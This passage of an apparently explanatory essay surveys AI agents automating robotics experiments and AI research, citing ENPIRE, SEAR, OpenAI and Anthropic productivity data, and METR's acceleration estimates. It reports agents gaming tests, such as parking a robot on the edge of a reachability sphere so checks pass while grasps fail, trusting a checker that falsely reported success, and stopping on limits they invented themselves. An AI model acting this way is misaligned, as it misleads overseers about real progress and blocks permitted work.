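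Graph-as-Policy avoids much of the problem. Its agents write code, which is abundant in language models' training data, and they practise in simulation, so the robot needs no human demonstrations of the new task. In simulated grocery tests, two vision-language-action models succeeded at least 96% of the time with objects in their usual places, but only 20% of the time when several kinds of change in position were combined. Graph-as-Policy succeeded 97% of the time with the same changes. The comparison favoured Graph-as-Policy, which received 3D models of the objects, while the vision-language-action models had trained on examples with little variation in position.

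The approach also relies on large datasets, because several skills in its library, such as recognising objects and choosing grasps, are neural networks trained on them. It can also be combined with vision-language-action models. When a graph first moved the arm's camera above the right object and then handed control to one of two such models, the two models' success rates rose from 20% to 39% and 66%.

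The USB-C test suggests that narrow jobs may not need a lot of recorded touch data either. The robot pressed the plug against the socket at different points in a one-centimetre square, and tried a full insertion where the plug moved more than 3 millimetres with less than 10 newtons of force. That rule can replace a lot of training data because plugs and sockets are rigid and always fit together the same way. Picking a match out of a full matchbox would need many more rules, and engineers don't know what most of them are.

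### Where simulators go wrong

Pulkit Agrawal, the MIT roboticist whose group built the glove, supports simulation. He told OPB in *ChatGPT can help write an essay* (2025) that robot models won't work if companies keep training them as they do now. Goldberg agrees that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Friction depends on microscopic features of a surface, and objects and grippers deform slightly when they touch. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

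O’Shei (2026), in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck*, makes a related objection to the new agent-built simulations. A program that has run only in a simulator is fitted to the simulator's assumptions, while a real arm has friction, noisy sensors and backlash (looseness in its gears). Wear changes friction and backlash over time, so a simulation that matches a new arm may not match it a year later.

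The results so far suggest that the gap between simulation and reality is small for simple jobs. The popcorn program succeeded in 94% of simulated runs and 90% of real ones, although the researchers had not tuned the simulation to their particular robot. But with only 20 real trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. Nearly all of the tasks also involved moving rigid objects slowly from one place to another. Chen and colleagues say their method needs more work before it can handle soft objects, moving targets or changing forces. The sponge test is a first step toward soft objects. Goldberg's team built that simulation from video only a year after he wrote that getting precise motion out of video would remain unsolved for the foreseeable future. However, Astra only had to predict how one sponge would behave against one bar, not solve the general problem.

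A better simulator would reduce the number of physical trials needed to develop a program, but engineers would still need physical trials to show that the program is reliable. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in a hundred trials, an engineer has to see about 300 trials in a row without a failure. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand takes about 3,000. At 67 seconds per trial, the first test would take under six hours and the second about 56, plus the time to put the objects back after each trial. Twenty identical robots could finish the longer test in about three hours, but somebody would have to build and install them first.

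## Experiments in which AI agents do robotics research

Robotics researchers look for better ways to make robots learn, whereas programming a robot for one job is engineering. Much of the research is a cycle they repeat hundreds of times: they put the objects back in place, run the robot policy, check whether the robot did the job, and change the training method or the code.

This cycle is slow on real robots because people have to run each attempt and reset the scene afterwards. Laboratories therefore wait days or weeks to learn how well a newly trained policy works, according to *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, a June 2026 SoTA Letters post by the founders of Safe Robotics. Their company is building a fleet of robots for other people's tests, so they have a commercial reason to stress the delay. Coding agents can already revise a training program in minutes. If machines could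 also reset the scene and judge the result, an agent could run experiments day and night.

### How ENPIRE automates the cycle

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and UC Berkeley, had coding agents do robotics research at eight robot stations. Each station had two arms, several cameras, a computer and its own agent. The robots' tasks were pushing a T-shaped block onto a matching outline (known as Push-T), inserting pins into 4-millimetre holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting the tail off a zip tie.

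The work has two stages. People take part in the first, which produces the Environment module, a set of programs that make a task safe to repeat, reset it and judge the result. People record a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent writes a program that tells the two apart. To check whether a zip tie is fastened, for example, the program uses two camera views to see if the strap passes through the head, because a single view can be misleading. The agent also writes a reset program, which often returns the robot straight to the hardest moment, such as holding a pin above its hole. People assess these programs and the agent improves them. The programs then stay fixed, so the agent can't raise its score later by making the test easier.

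The second stage runs without people and uses the other three modules. The Rollout module runs a policy on the robot and records video, movements and results. The agent uses the Policy Improvement module to change how the policy works. It can train a neural network to copy demonstrations, use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score), or write ordinary control code. In the Evolution module, agents study the records, read research papers and decide what to try next. They share their code, so an agent at one station can copy a change that worked at another.

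The agents developed policies with a 99% success rate on Push-T, pin insertion and zip-tie cutting. However, Xiao and colleagues count a run as a success if the robot finishes the task within eight retries. If each try were independent, a robot that succeeded 44% of the time would reach 99% in eight tries. The tries aren't independent, because the robot can see what went wrong and correct it, which is a useful skill. But in a factory that needs a part inserted every few seconds, the success rate on the first try matters more.

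The target for pin insertion was 50 successes in a row, far short of the 300 or so needed to show 99% reliability.

Push-T also shows how much harder the cycle is on a real robot than in simulation. Agents using GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 all solved the task in simulation by writing control code. The first two reached 95% within about two hours, and Kimi took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed. In simulation, when an agent changes one line and the result improves, the change is usually the reason. On a real table, friction and the block's movement vary between trials, so the improvement may be luck.

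### Eight robots instead of one

Xiao and colleagues then measured how much faster the agents reached the same performance with more robots.

| | One robot | Eight robots | Speed-up | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | About 5 hours | About 2 hours | 2.5 | From 5 to 16 hours |
| Pin insertion | Over 1.5 hours | About 40 minutes | About 2.3 | From 1.5 to 5.3 hours |

Using eight times as many robots and agents therefore made the work only about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, that would mean about a third of the work can't be split among them, so even a thousand robots would be only about three times as fast as one.

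The figures also give a rough value for λ, the exponent in the ideas equation that accounts for losses from working in parallel. Eight raised to the power of 0.4 is about 2.3, so λ here is about 0.4, well below the 0.75 that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for research as a whole. This estimate is based on only two tasks, and it is probably pessimistic because all eight agents were pursuing the same narrow goal. Eight robots working on different problems would duplicate much less work.

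Some of the loss came from coordination. Agents in larger teams spent more time summarising each other's work, so each robot was idle more of the time. The number of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) grew roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. A laboratory in a hurry might accept this inefficiency, but it would pay for more than three times as much robot time, and its token use would grow by even more.

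Running fewer physical trials is a cheaper way to speed up the cycle. In *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), an agent built a rough simulation of the robot's workspace from a photograph and practised there on tasks it invented. The agent then got five trials on the real robot, about ten minutes in all. After each trial, it corrected the simulation until the simulated robot failed in the same way as the real one. It then tested several possible fixes in the simulation and chose one for the next real trial.

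The finished programs succeeded in 26 of 30 real trials at putting plates in a tote, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. A version of ENPIRE that the SimEX team built for comparison succeeded in 3 of 30. The comparison puts ENPIRE at a disadvantage, because it relies on long series of automatic trials and got only five. The ten minutes also exclude the simulated practice and the agent's thinking time, and a person still reset the scene between trials. The towel result is impressive even so, because the robot folded the towel in 8 of 10 trials although the simulator modelled cloth only coarsely.

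Hu and colleagues also found direct evidence that improvements in general AI carry over to robotics. In a simulated version of the barcode task, replacing only GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra raised the success rate from 67% to 82%.

### Learning, or just trying again

An agent's success rate can rise with the number of attempts even if it learns nothing from them. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of writing a working program each time it starts from scratch. After ten attempts, there is an 89% chance that at least one program works.

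*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) covered seven AI models, 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. The study compared one long session with the best of three sessions, each a third as long. It also compared agents that kept a library of code and notes from earlier tasks with agents that started each task afresh. A separate program graded the finished policies on starting positions that the agents had never seen. The team ran most of the simulated tests three times because identical setups often gave very different results.

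The benefit of one long session over several short ones depended on how soon the model first succeeded. On the hardest group of simulated tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol typically had its first success after 21 minutes, and three 40-minute sessions did slightly better than one two-hour session, with a success rate of 48.5% against 46.9%. Kimi K3 typically needed 88 minutes, and splitting its time cut its success rate from 30.1% to 6.4%.

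The value of saved skills depended on how well the model did without them:

| Success rate without saved skills | Average gain from saved skills |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | 3.0 percentage points |
| 30% to 80% | 12.0 points |
| Above 80% | 0.9 points |

A model gains little from its saved experience if it is weak, because little of that experience is worth reusing, or if it is strong, because it has little room to improve. As a model gets better at a fixed set of tasks, the boost from its own experience would therefore be temporary rather than accelerating. To keep benefiting, it would have to move on to harder tasks where it again succeeds only some of the time.

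Whether a library helps also depends on its contents. On the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46.9% with no library and 42.4% with its own, but 60.6% with one written by Claude Opus 5. Opus had saved general routines for gripping and moving, and because these routines are ordinary code, other models can reuse them. A laboratory could copy such a library to a thousand robots at almost no cost. This is one way robots could improve faster than people, who must each learn manual skills for themselves.

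Mistakes spread in the same way. In one run, Opus wrote a program to check whether an object was in the right place and calibrated it on just 16 attempts. The checker then reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were wrong. Every later session repeated the error, because the agent stopped trying when the checker reported success and had saved the checker's result as a fact. That run ended with a score of 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

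### From practice to new scenes

Each agent practised each physical task for up to 12 hours. It also had to learn to reset the scene, for instance by taking the banana back out of the bowl. Practice on most tasks ended early if the robot succeeded ten times in a row. A person then set up ten new scenes, and the robot tried each one once with the finished program.

In six cases, a robot reached ten successes in a row. Only one of those six programs then succeeded on all ten new scenes, and two scored 40%. The others did worse because the agents' own resets during practice rarely produced difficult starting positions. Only 10 of Opus's 64 practice attempts at Push-T required turning the block by more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 new scenes.

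The same problem appeared in simulated tests. Opus's programs succeeded 88% of the time on new starting positions in tasks it had practised, but only 60% when the scene changed or the hardware had a fault. They succeeded 33% of the time on new tasks, which Opus could prepare for only by exploring.

Wang and colleagues examined 116 failures and partial failures on the physical robots and found that none of the scenes was physically impossible. In 87 cases, the robot stopped because of a limit or rule that the agent had written itself, often after a single mishap during practice. Fable 5.1, for example, set a limit of 49 centimetres on its arm's reach, though tilting the gripper by 15 degrees would have extended the reach to 56. The agents seldom tested such rules later.

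One way around this is to keep the model in control while the robot works, so that the model looks at the scene before each command instead of running a finished program. With live control, GPT-6 Astra's average score across the five tasks rose from 41% to 88%. In at least 9 of its 25 live runs, it used a new picture to notice and fix a mistake. Fable 5.1 gained nothing from live control, scoring 66% live and 70% with finished programs, because it wrote scripts to issue nearly all its commands. The test was small, with one practice run per model and five scenes per task instead of ten.

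Live control also takes much more robot time. Across all models, a live run took a median of 12.8 minutes, compared with 3.8 for a finished program. The difference was largest for putting a banana in a bowl, where Astra took 12.8 minutes and scored 80% live, but took 1.3 minutes and scored 50% with its finished program. In the time of one live run, the finished program could have made nearly ten attempts and placed about five bananas. Live control is therefore better suited to rare, varied jobs, or jobs where a mistake is expensive, than to repetitive work.

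During practice, the robots were carrying out an attempt for only 34% to 42% of the time. They spent the rest waiting while the agents read, thought and wrote code. If the agents did all this instantly and made the same number of attempts, practice would go 2.4 to 2.9 times faster, and its speed would then be limited by the robots' movements. Hardware is therefore not always the slow part, but faster AI would bring only a modest gain unless the agents also needed fewer attempts.

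### Choosing the best version

When an agent produces many versions of a policy, choosing which to keep is difficult. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (Yu, 2026) presents AgenticRobotics, a system that trains a policy, evaluates it and chooses the next change without human involvement. The paper tests the system on ten household tasks in simulation.

In the system's second round, a policy scored 63% and became the champion. None of the later rounds, up to the 26th, produced anything better. But when Yu measured the champion again over 1,200 trials, it scored only 56.5%. Its original score came from just 100 trials, in which a policy that really succeeds 56.5% of the time can easily score anywhere from 47% to 66%. The highest of many such scores is therefore likely to be too high. Yu calculated that picking the best of 27 would overstate a policy's success rate by almost ten percentage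 points.

In another test, the system had to choose among eight saved versions from a single training run, using their scores on five of the tasks. The versions it chose averaged between 50.0% and 53.9% on the other five tasks, depending on how cautious its selection rule was. Taking the last version gave 60.0%. The paper calls this the human choice, although it is a fixed rule that involves no engineer's judgement of the results. The rule also had an advantage here because the policy kept improving throughout training, which made the last version the best. If training had gone wrong near the end, choosing by score might have worked better.

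The system did well at not replacing good policies with worse ones. Under its strictest rule, it made that mistake in about one in a thousand simulated runs. This makes it safer to leave a system running overnight, but it doesn't improve the policies.

The problem would be worse on real robots. At the pace of the Graph-as-Policy arm, 100 trials would take nearly two hours, and halving the random error would take four times as many trials. Using more agents also increases the amount of testing needed, because they produce more versions to compare.

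### Why improvements may not add up

An AI agent can make many changes that pass tests and still not get a robot to complete its task. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Jiaming Wang (2026) ran an agent for 123 rounds over several weeks to improve a robot in a simulated kitchen. The robot had to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge and move anything already there to another shelf. The agent watched the robot fail, wrote new skills or installed other AI models, and kept the changes that passed a series of tests, but the robot never completed the task.

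The agent did make some real discoveries. Nobody had told it that the bottles started out of the robot's view. After the test program correctly reported that they weren't visible, the agent requested software for choosing where to look, found a bug in it, and built a skill that made the robot search the room.

But the fridge task has about 15 steps, and the robot has to get all of them right. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole task works 21% of the time, and improving a single step to 99% raises that only to 23%. Later steps are also hard to improve because the robot seldom reaches them. In Wang's experiment, more than half of the fridge attempts failed at the first step and almost none got past the fourth, so nearly all the accepted changes were to the robot's vision. Late in the project, the agent found a better way of gripping that also worked in new scenes, but five rounds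 later the robot still hadn't completed a task.

Wang argues that agents improve software readily because a failed test usually reveals the cause, the fix is in code the agent can change, and the test can be repeated exactly with little effort. In robotics, engineers have to create each of those conditions. In this experiment, one test treated everything within a sphere around the arm as reachable. The agent learned to park the robot with its target exactly on the sphere's surface, where later grasps failed. People made 113 repairs to the tests and the information given to the agent, about two for every accepted change the agent made to the robot's skills.

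This is one experiment on one difficult task, and a different design might have succeeded. ENPIRE's better results came from short tasks with carefully built tests, and its resets often skipped the easy early steps.

### Faster research or automated tuning

The agents in these experiments mostly did tuning, which means trying known techniques and settings until the score goes up. The ENPIRE agents tried more than 70 ideas for pin insertion, and a few produced most of the progress. The best idea raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. It was a penalty roboticists already used, which keeps a policy trained by reinforcement learning close to recorded demonstrations. Changing how many examples the policy trained on at once added 0.9 points. Tuning is useful and takes up much of a robotics researcher's time, but here it didn't give other laboratories a new method.

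Agents have also done some diagnosis, which is closer to research. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026), Claude ran more than 70 experiments on training a simulated four-legged robot to walk over rough ground. When the simulator kept freezing, Claude tested several explanations, such as too many robots running at once, and traced the problem to ground with boxes and stairs. It switched to smoother ground, which made long training runs possible, and borrowed four scoring rules from another project's public code. The error in the robot's speed fell from 0.38 to 0.263, but the last two of the 14 rounds brought no improvement.

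The diagnosis saved the project, although removing the boxes and stairs also made the task easier. The choice of score mattered too. One later change raised the robot's total reward from 153 to 174 because it gave more points for the same behaviour, while the robot's speed became less accurate. Khandelwal and Gupta describe the result as a local optimum, meaning that small changes no longer helped. Further progress might have required a different approach, and a person had set the direction of each phase.

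Agents find it harder to notice that they need a different approach. In the fridge experiment, the robot's vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one. The agent kept adding geometric rules until that skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. When someone showed four pictures from the robot's camera to a small vision-language model, which can relate an instruction to a whole image, it identified the top shelf in all of them. The agent adopted this kind of model only after a person suggested it, and then failed to connect the first ones it adopted to the robot's program.

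Part of SEAR comes closer to AI that trains its own successors. Opus 5 trained vision-language-action models on recordings of robots running its own control programs. The trained model beat the original program on only 15 of 305 tasks, did worse on 126 and tied on the rest. When the camera was moved, however, the model succeeded 69% of the time, while the programs' success rate fell to 9%. Training made the skills more robust but rarely extended them, so this is weak evidence for a loop in which each generation of robot policies produces a more capable one.

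People still choose the problems, decide what counts as success and build most of the test setup. For robots that work inside the body, people may also approve every trial. In *EndoRSI* (2026), an agent improved the control program of an endoscope robot. Investigators set the goal, proposed how to divide up the task and authorised each physical run. The agent could revise the program between runs but had no access to the camera or motors while the robot was operating.

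None of the ENPIRE, SEAR or quadruped experiments compared agents with engineers doing the same job without them, so they don't measure any speed-up for the research as a whole. Xiao and colleagues report that their agents mastered pin insertion faster than a leading training method that keeps a person in the loop. But this comparison covers only one method and one task, and it starts after people have helped to build the resets and tests.

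Setup time could easily matter more than everything the agents do afterwards. Suppose an engineer needs 40 hours to prepare a new task and one robot then needs 5 hours to learn it. Using eight robots would cut the total from 45 hours to about 42, a speed-up of 1.07. If the agents could prepare the task in 4 hours, the total with one robot would fall to 9 hours, a speed-up of 5. There are early signs that agents could do some of this preparation. The ENPIRE agents wrote most of the reset and checking programs themselves, and a written summary of what they learned from inserting pins helped them seat graphics cards. In the fridge experiment, when the agent declined to change a skill and explained why, it had often found a real fault in the tests.

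## Records from AI companies and software teams

The companies that build AI agents use them for research more heavily than anyone else, so agents should change the pace of progress in AI research first. These companies record how long agents run, what they cost and how much code they write. But they have no comparison group working without AI, so they compare the present with the past, when they also had fewer chips, different staff and different problems.

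Faster AI research would matter to every other field because they can all use the same models. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with GPT-6 Astra, their simulated robot got better at scanning barcodes without anyone making a discovery in robotics. If AI companies improved their models twice as fast, a robotics laboratory would get two years of such gains in one. Better models could also do more of the research needed to build their successors, and if they did all of it, that would be recursive self-improvement.

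### What OpenAI's researchers hand to agents

OpenAI published measurements of its own research in September and November. According to the September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked.

An agent-workday is eight hours of running time by one agent. If a researcher starts an agent that starts two more, and all three run for eight hours, that counts as three agent-workdays even if they produce nothing useful. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the 3.1 figure therefore means 24.8 hours of running time per human workday. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, agents were running 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher each day, and the median researcher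 was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. These figures don't measure how much the AI helped the researchers.

Success rates are more informative. For the September report, an AI classifier examined agents' work, judged whether they had succeeded and estimated how long each task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that were estimated to take a person four to eight hours. A researcher who has to keep checking on an agent doesn't save all of that time.

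The November report estimates that the share of tasks agents finished without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks changed over those months, so researchers may also have got better at choosing what to delegate.

The mix of tasks that researchers delegate could greatly affect agents' overall success rate, because success varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing inference code, which runs finished models for users. If researchers delegated equal numbers of both, agents would succeed 52% of the time. If monitoring grew to three quarters of the tasks, the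 rate would rise to 66% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew most between January and August. Researchers may also have started to delegate harder tasks, which would hide some of the agents' improvement.

More code and more agents have not led to a matching increase in experiments. According to the September report, experiments per active researcher reached a record high in August, though OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too. In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, LessWrong user Grendel1209 (2026) examined the November charts and found that code per contributor had risen to roughly eight times its earlier level, while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off.

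Limited computing power is a likely reason. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to high-security research systems after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, the chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved other work onto the freed chips and made up about 85% of the drop. When the chips are always busy, researchers who work faster can't simply run more experiments, so they have to choose better ones or reduce the computing power each one uses.

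OpenAI also asked 101 people what share of their team they would hypothetically give up to have frontier agents for three months, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies a speed-up of about 1.7, because 60% of the team with agents would do as much as the whole team without them. Interviewees criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights for training the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. This is some direct evidence of AI contributing ideas, as well as labour, to its successor.

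### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic published similar records in June in *When AI builds itself*. It reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

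In a July note, METR (2026) considered what eight times as much code implies for research output. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, and code and other work can partly replace each other (an elasticity of substitution of 1), output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. If the other work were a strict bottleneck, output could at most double, and more than twice as much code would be of no use. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that much of the new code has little value.

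In this analysis, Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025 and concludes that research output per person has more than doubled. One objection on LessWrong is that programmers may now test many more product ideas but find good ones only about as often as before. The amount of code could then rise eightfold while useful output barely changed.

Anthropic also polled 130 employees on its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower, partly because METR had found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research wanted to know what the question was and how long people spent answering it.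 METR (2026) had similar complaints about an earlier Anthropic staff survey, including its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

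Anthropic warns that the 52-fold gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was and is not a real-world training speed-up. Code that experts have already optimised for a large training run has far less waste to remove. The comparison between models is still useful because they all started from the same code.

Agents have also completed a whole research project, on how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Success was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rules. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to Anthropic's full-scale models, so the score overstates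 how much the project contributed to real AI development.

### From more code to more software

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

This is good evidence that AI can raise output in ordinary commercial work without increasing the number of obvious failures. But the firm had made output a target, which gave developers a reason to split large changes into several small ones. A low reversal rate also doesn't prove that the changes were useful, because nobody needs to reverse a harmless feature, even if no customers wanted it.

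Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. By Amdahl's law, making coding 2.8 times faster makes the whole process 1.3 times faster if coding originally took about 36% of the time. The gap is therefore about what one would expect if most of the work behind a release is not coding.

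Reviewing the extra code uses up some of the gain. Suppose ten engineers each write five changes a week, and a colleague spends half an hour checking each one. Review takes the team 25 hours a week. If they write eight times as many changes, it takes 200 hours, or half the team's working time. Anthropic says human review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

Checking results can be a problem in research too. OpenAI released a collection of AI-produced mathematical results on October 6. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to the revision history that The Rundown AI describes. Results from robot experiments would take longer to check than mathematical ones because someone would have to repeat the trials.

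Faster coding also makes it harder to choose what to work on. Anthropic's employees now produce far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Unless it gets better at choosing among them, most of the extra proposals add little.

People do some work only because it now takes much less labour. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic would hardly have spent four years of an engineer's time on it, so the gain is the value of fewer errors rather than four years of saved labour. The download figures may reflect the same problem, although even excellent new software competes for a limited number of users.

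### Whether AI can remove these bottlenecks

The companies respond that AI is taking over the slow steps too. A Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes to Anthropic's codebase. Anthropic tested the tool on old code and found that reviewing every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. OpenAI staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. Fewer researchers now attend the sessions where several teams help them with their experiments, and one team stopped holding these sessions so it could work on other improvements.

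On choosing problems, Anthropic replies that most AI progress doesn't depend on brilliant ideas. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and agents are good at this. Even if Claude never learns to choose directions well, people could spend nearly all their time choosing them and leave the rest to Claude. Anthropic also thinks research judgment may be another skill that models lack for a while and then acquire.

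Its evidence for that is mixed. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared the models' suggestions with the researcher's choices. It preferred the suggestion 51% of the time for the best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Models may therefore be useful for catching mistakes sooner than they can replace a good researcher's judgment.

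The companies have also tried to measure how quickly AI is taking over the whole process. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from work records and internal messages, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site IT之家. Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude rated that contribution on a scale from no AI to full autonomy.

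Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that it did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. None of the work was fully autonomous. The rapid rise may exaggerate the underlying change, because the scale has only a few levels and many tasks can move up a level at the same time. Over 90% of the work had reached at least the level below, where people and AI collaborate, so a modest improvement in the models could have moved a large share of it up a level.

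Both companies sell these agents, so they benefit from impressive numbers. OpenAI repeated the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay for business customers about how more capable models let them spend more and take on more work. But Anthropic also has a reason to avoid reporting that AI has doubled the pace of progress, because doing so would cross a threshold in its safety policy and bring more scrutiny.

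The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the research speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 but described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

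### Are the models themselves improving faster?

Productivity gains matter to other fields only if they lead to better models. To find out whether they do, METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI for free for the work. METR used this evidence to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

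The published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data range from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that adding the latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

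METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If progress is now twice as fast as before, it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the 80% figure rests largely on METR's judgment of data that outsiders can't check. The index also mostly covers well-specified tasks, where agents were already strongest.

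Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than twofold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half of the progress and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total.

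Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and can replace each other with an elasticity of 1, tripling the pace with the same computing power requires nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates four to nine times. She settles on about ten times because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

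Self-reports have been unreliable, so the agreement between ten and twelve provides limited reassurance. The calculation also depends on the elasticity. At 0.5, the median that Ahmadpoor and Jones found across scientific fields, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace at which algorithms improve, which isn't enough. So if METR is right about the acceleration and its cause, either thinking can replace experiments more easily in AI research than in most fields, or Anthropic has also had much more computing power for experiments.

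Evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Grendel1209 argues that the company's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), should lower confidence in METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and a similar acceleration should be visible at OpenAI. The levelling off in experiments counts against an acceleration. The report also tracks overall model progress with OpenAI's version of the capabilities index, but the company has published a more direct measure separately.

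Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before any later training. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. This faster improvement in the models could come from larger training runs as well as from better ideas from researchers or agents. It also doesn't mean that the models' useful abilities are improving seven times as fast.

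Measures of model progress also lag behind the research. An improvement becomes visible only once it is in a model, so the latest figures may miss gains that agents produced this autumn (METR, 2026). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to a further increase in pace over the next year. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But because ideas get harder to find, AI has to speed up researchers more and more just to keep progress at twice the old pace.

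Anthropic expects robotics to follow quickly if AI becomes able to build its own successors, but says this alone would not immediately change industrial production. Companies could download a better robot policy the day it came out, but they would still need robots to run it on.

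## Case reports from laboratories, chip design and drug development

Tests take longer in most of science and engineering than in software. Case reports, which describe single projects where AI did part of the work, show how much this matters. They range from mathematics, where a computer can check a proof within a day, to medicine, where it can take years to learn whether a drug works.

Fast checks let an agent make up for a low success rate by trying many times. If one in a hundred of its designs works, it needs a hundred tries on average to find a good one.

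| Time to check one design | Average time to find a good one, checking one at a time |
|---|---|
| One minute | Under two hours |
| One week | About two years |
| One year | A century |

A laboratory can test many designs at once, but it has to pay for every test. If the time it takes to check a design matters most, AI should already have produced finished results in fields where checks are fast, and mostly promising candidates in fields where they are slow.

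### Results that a computer can check

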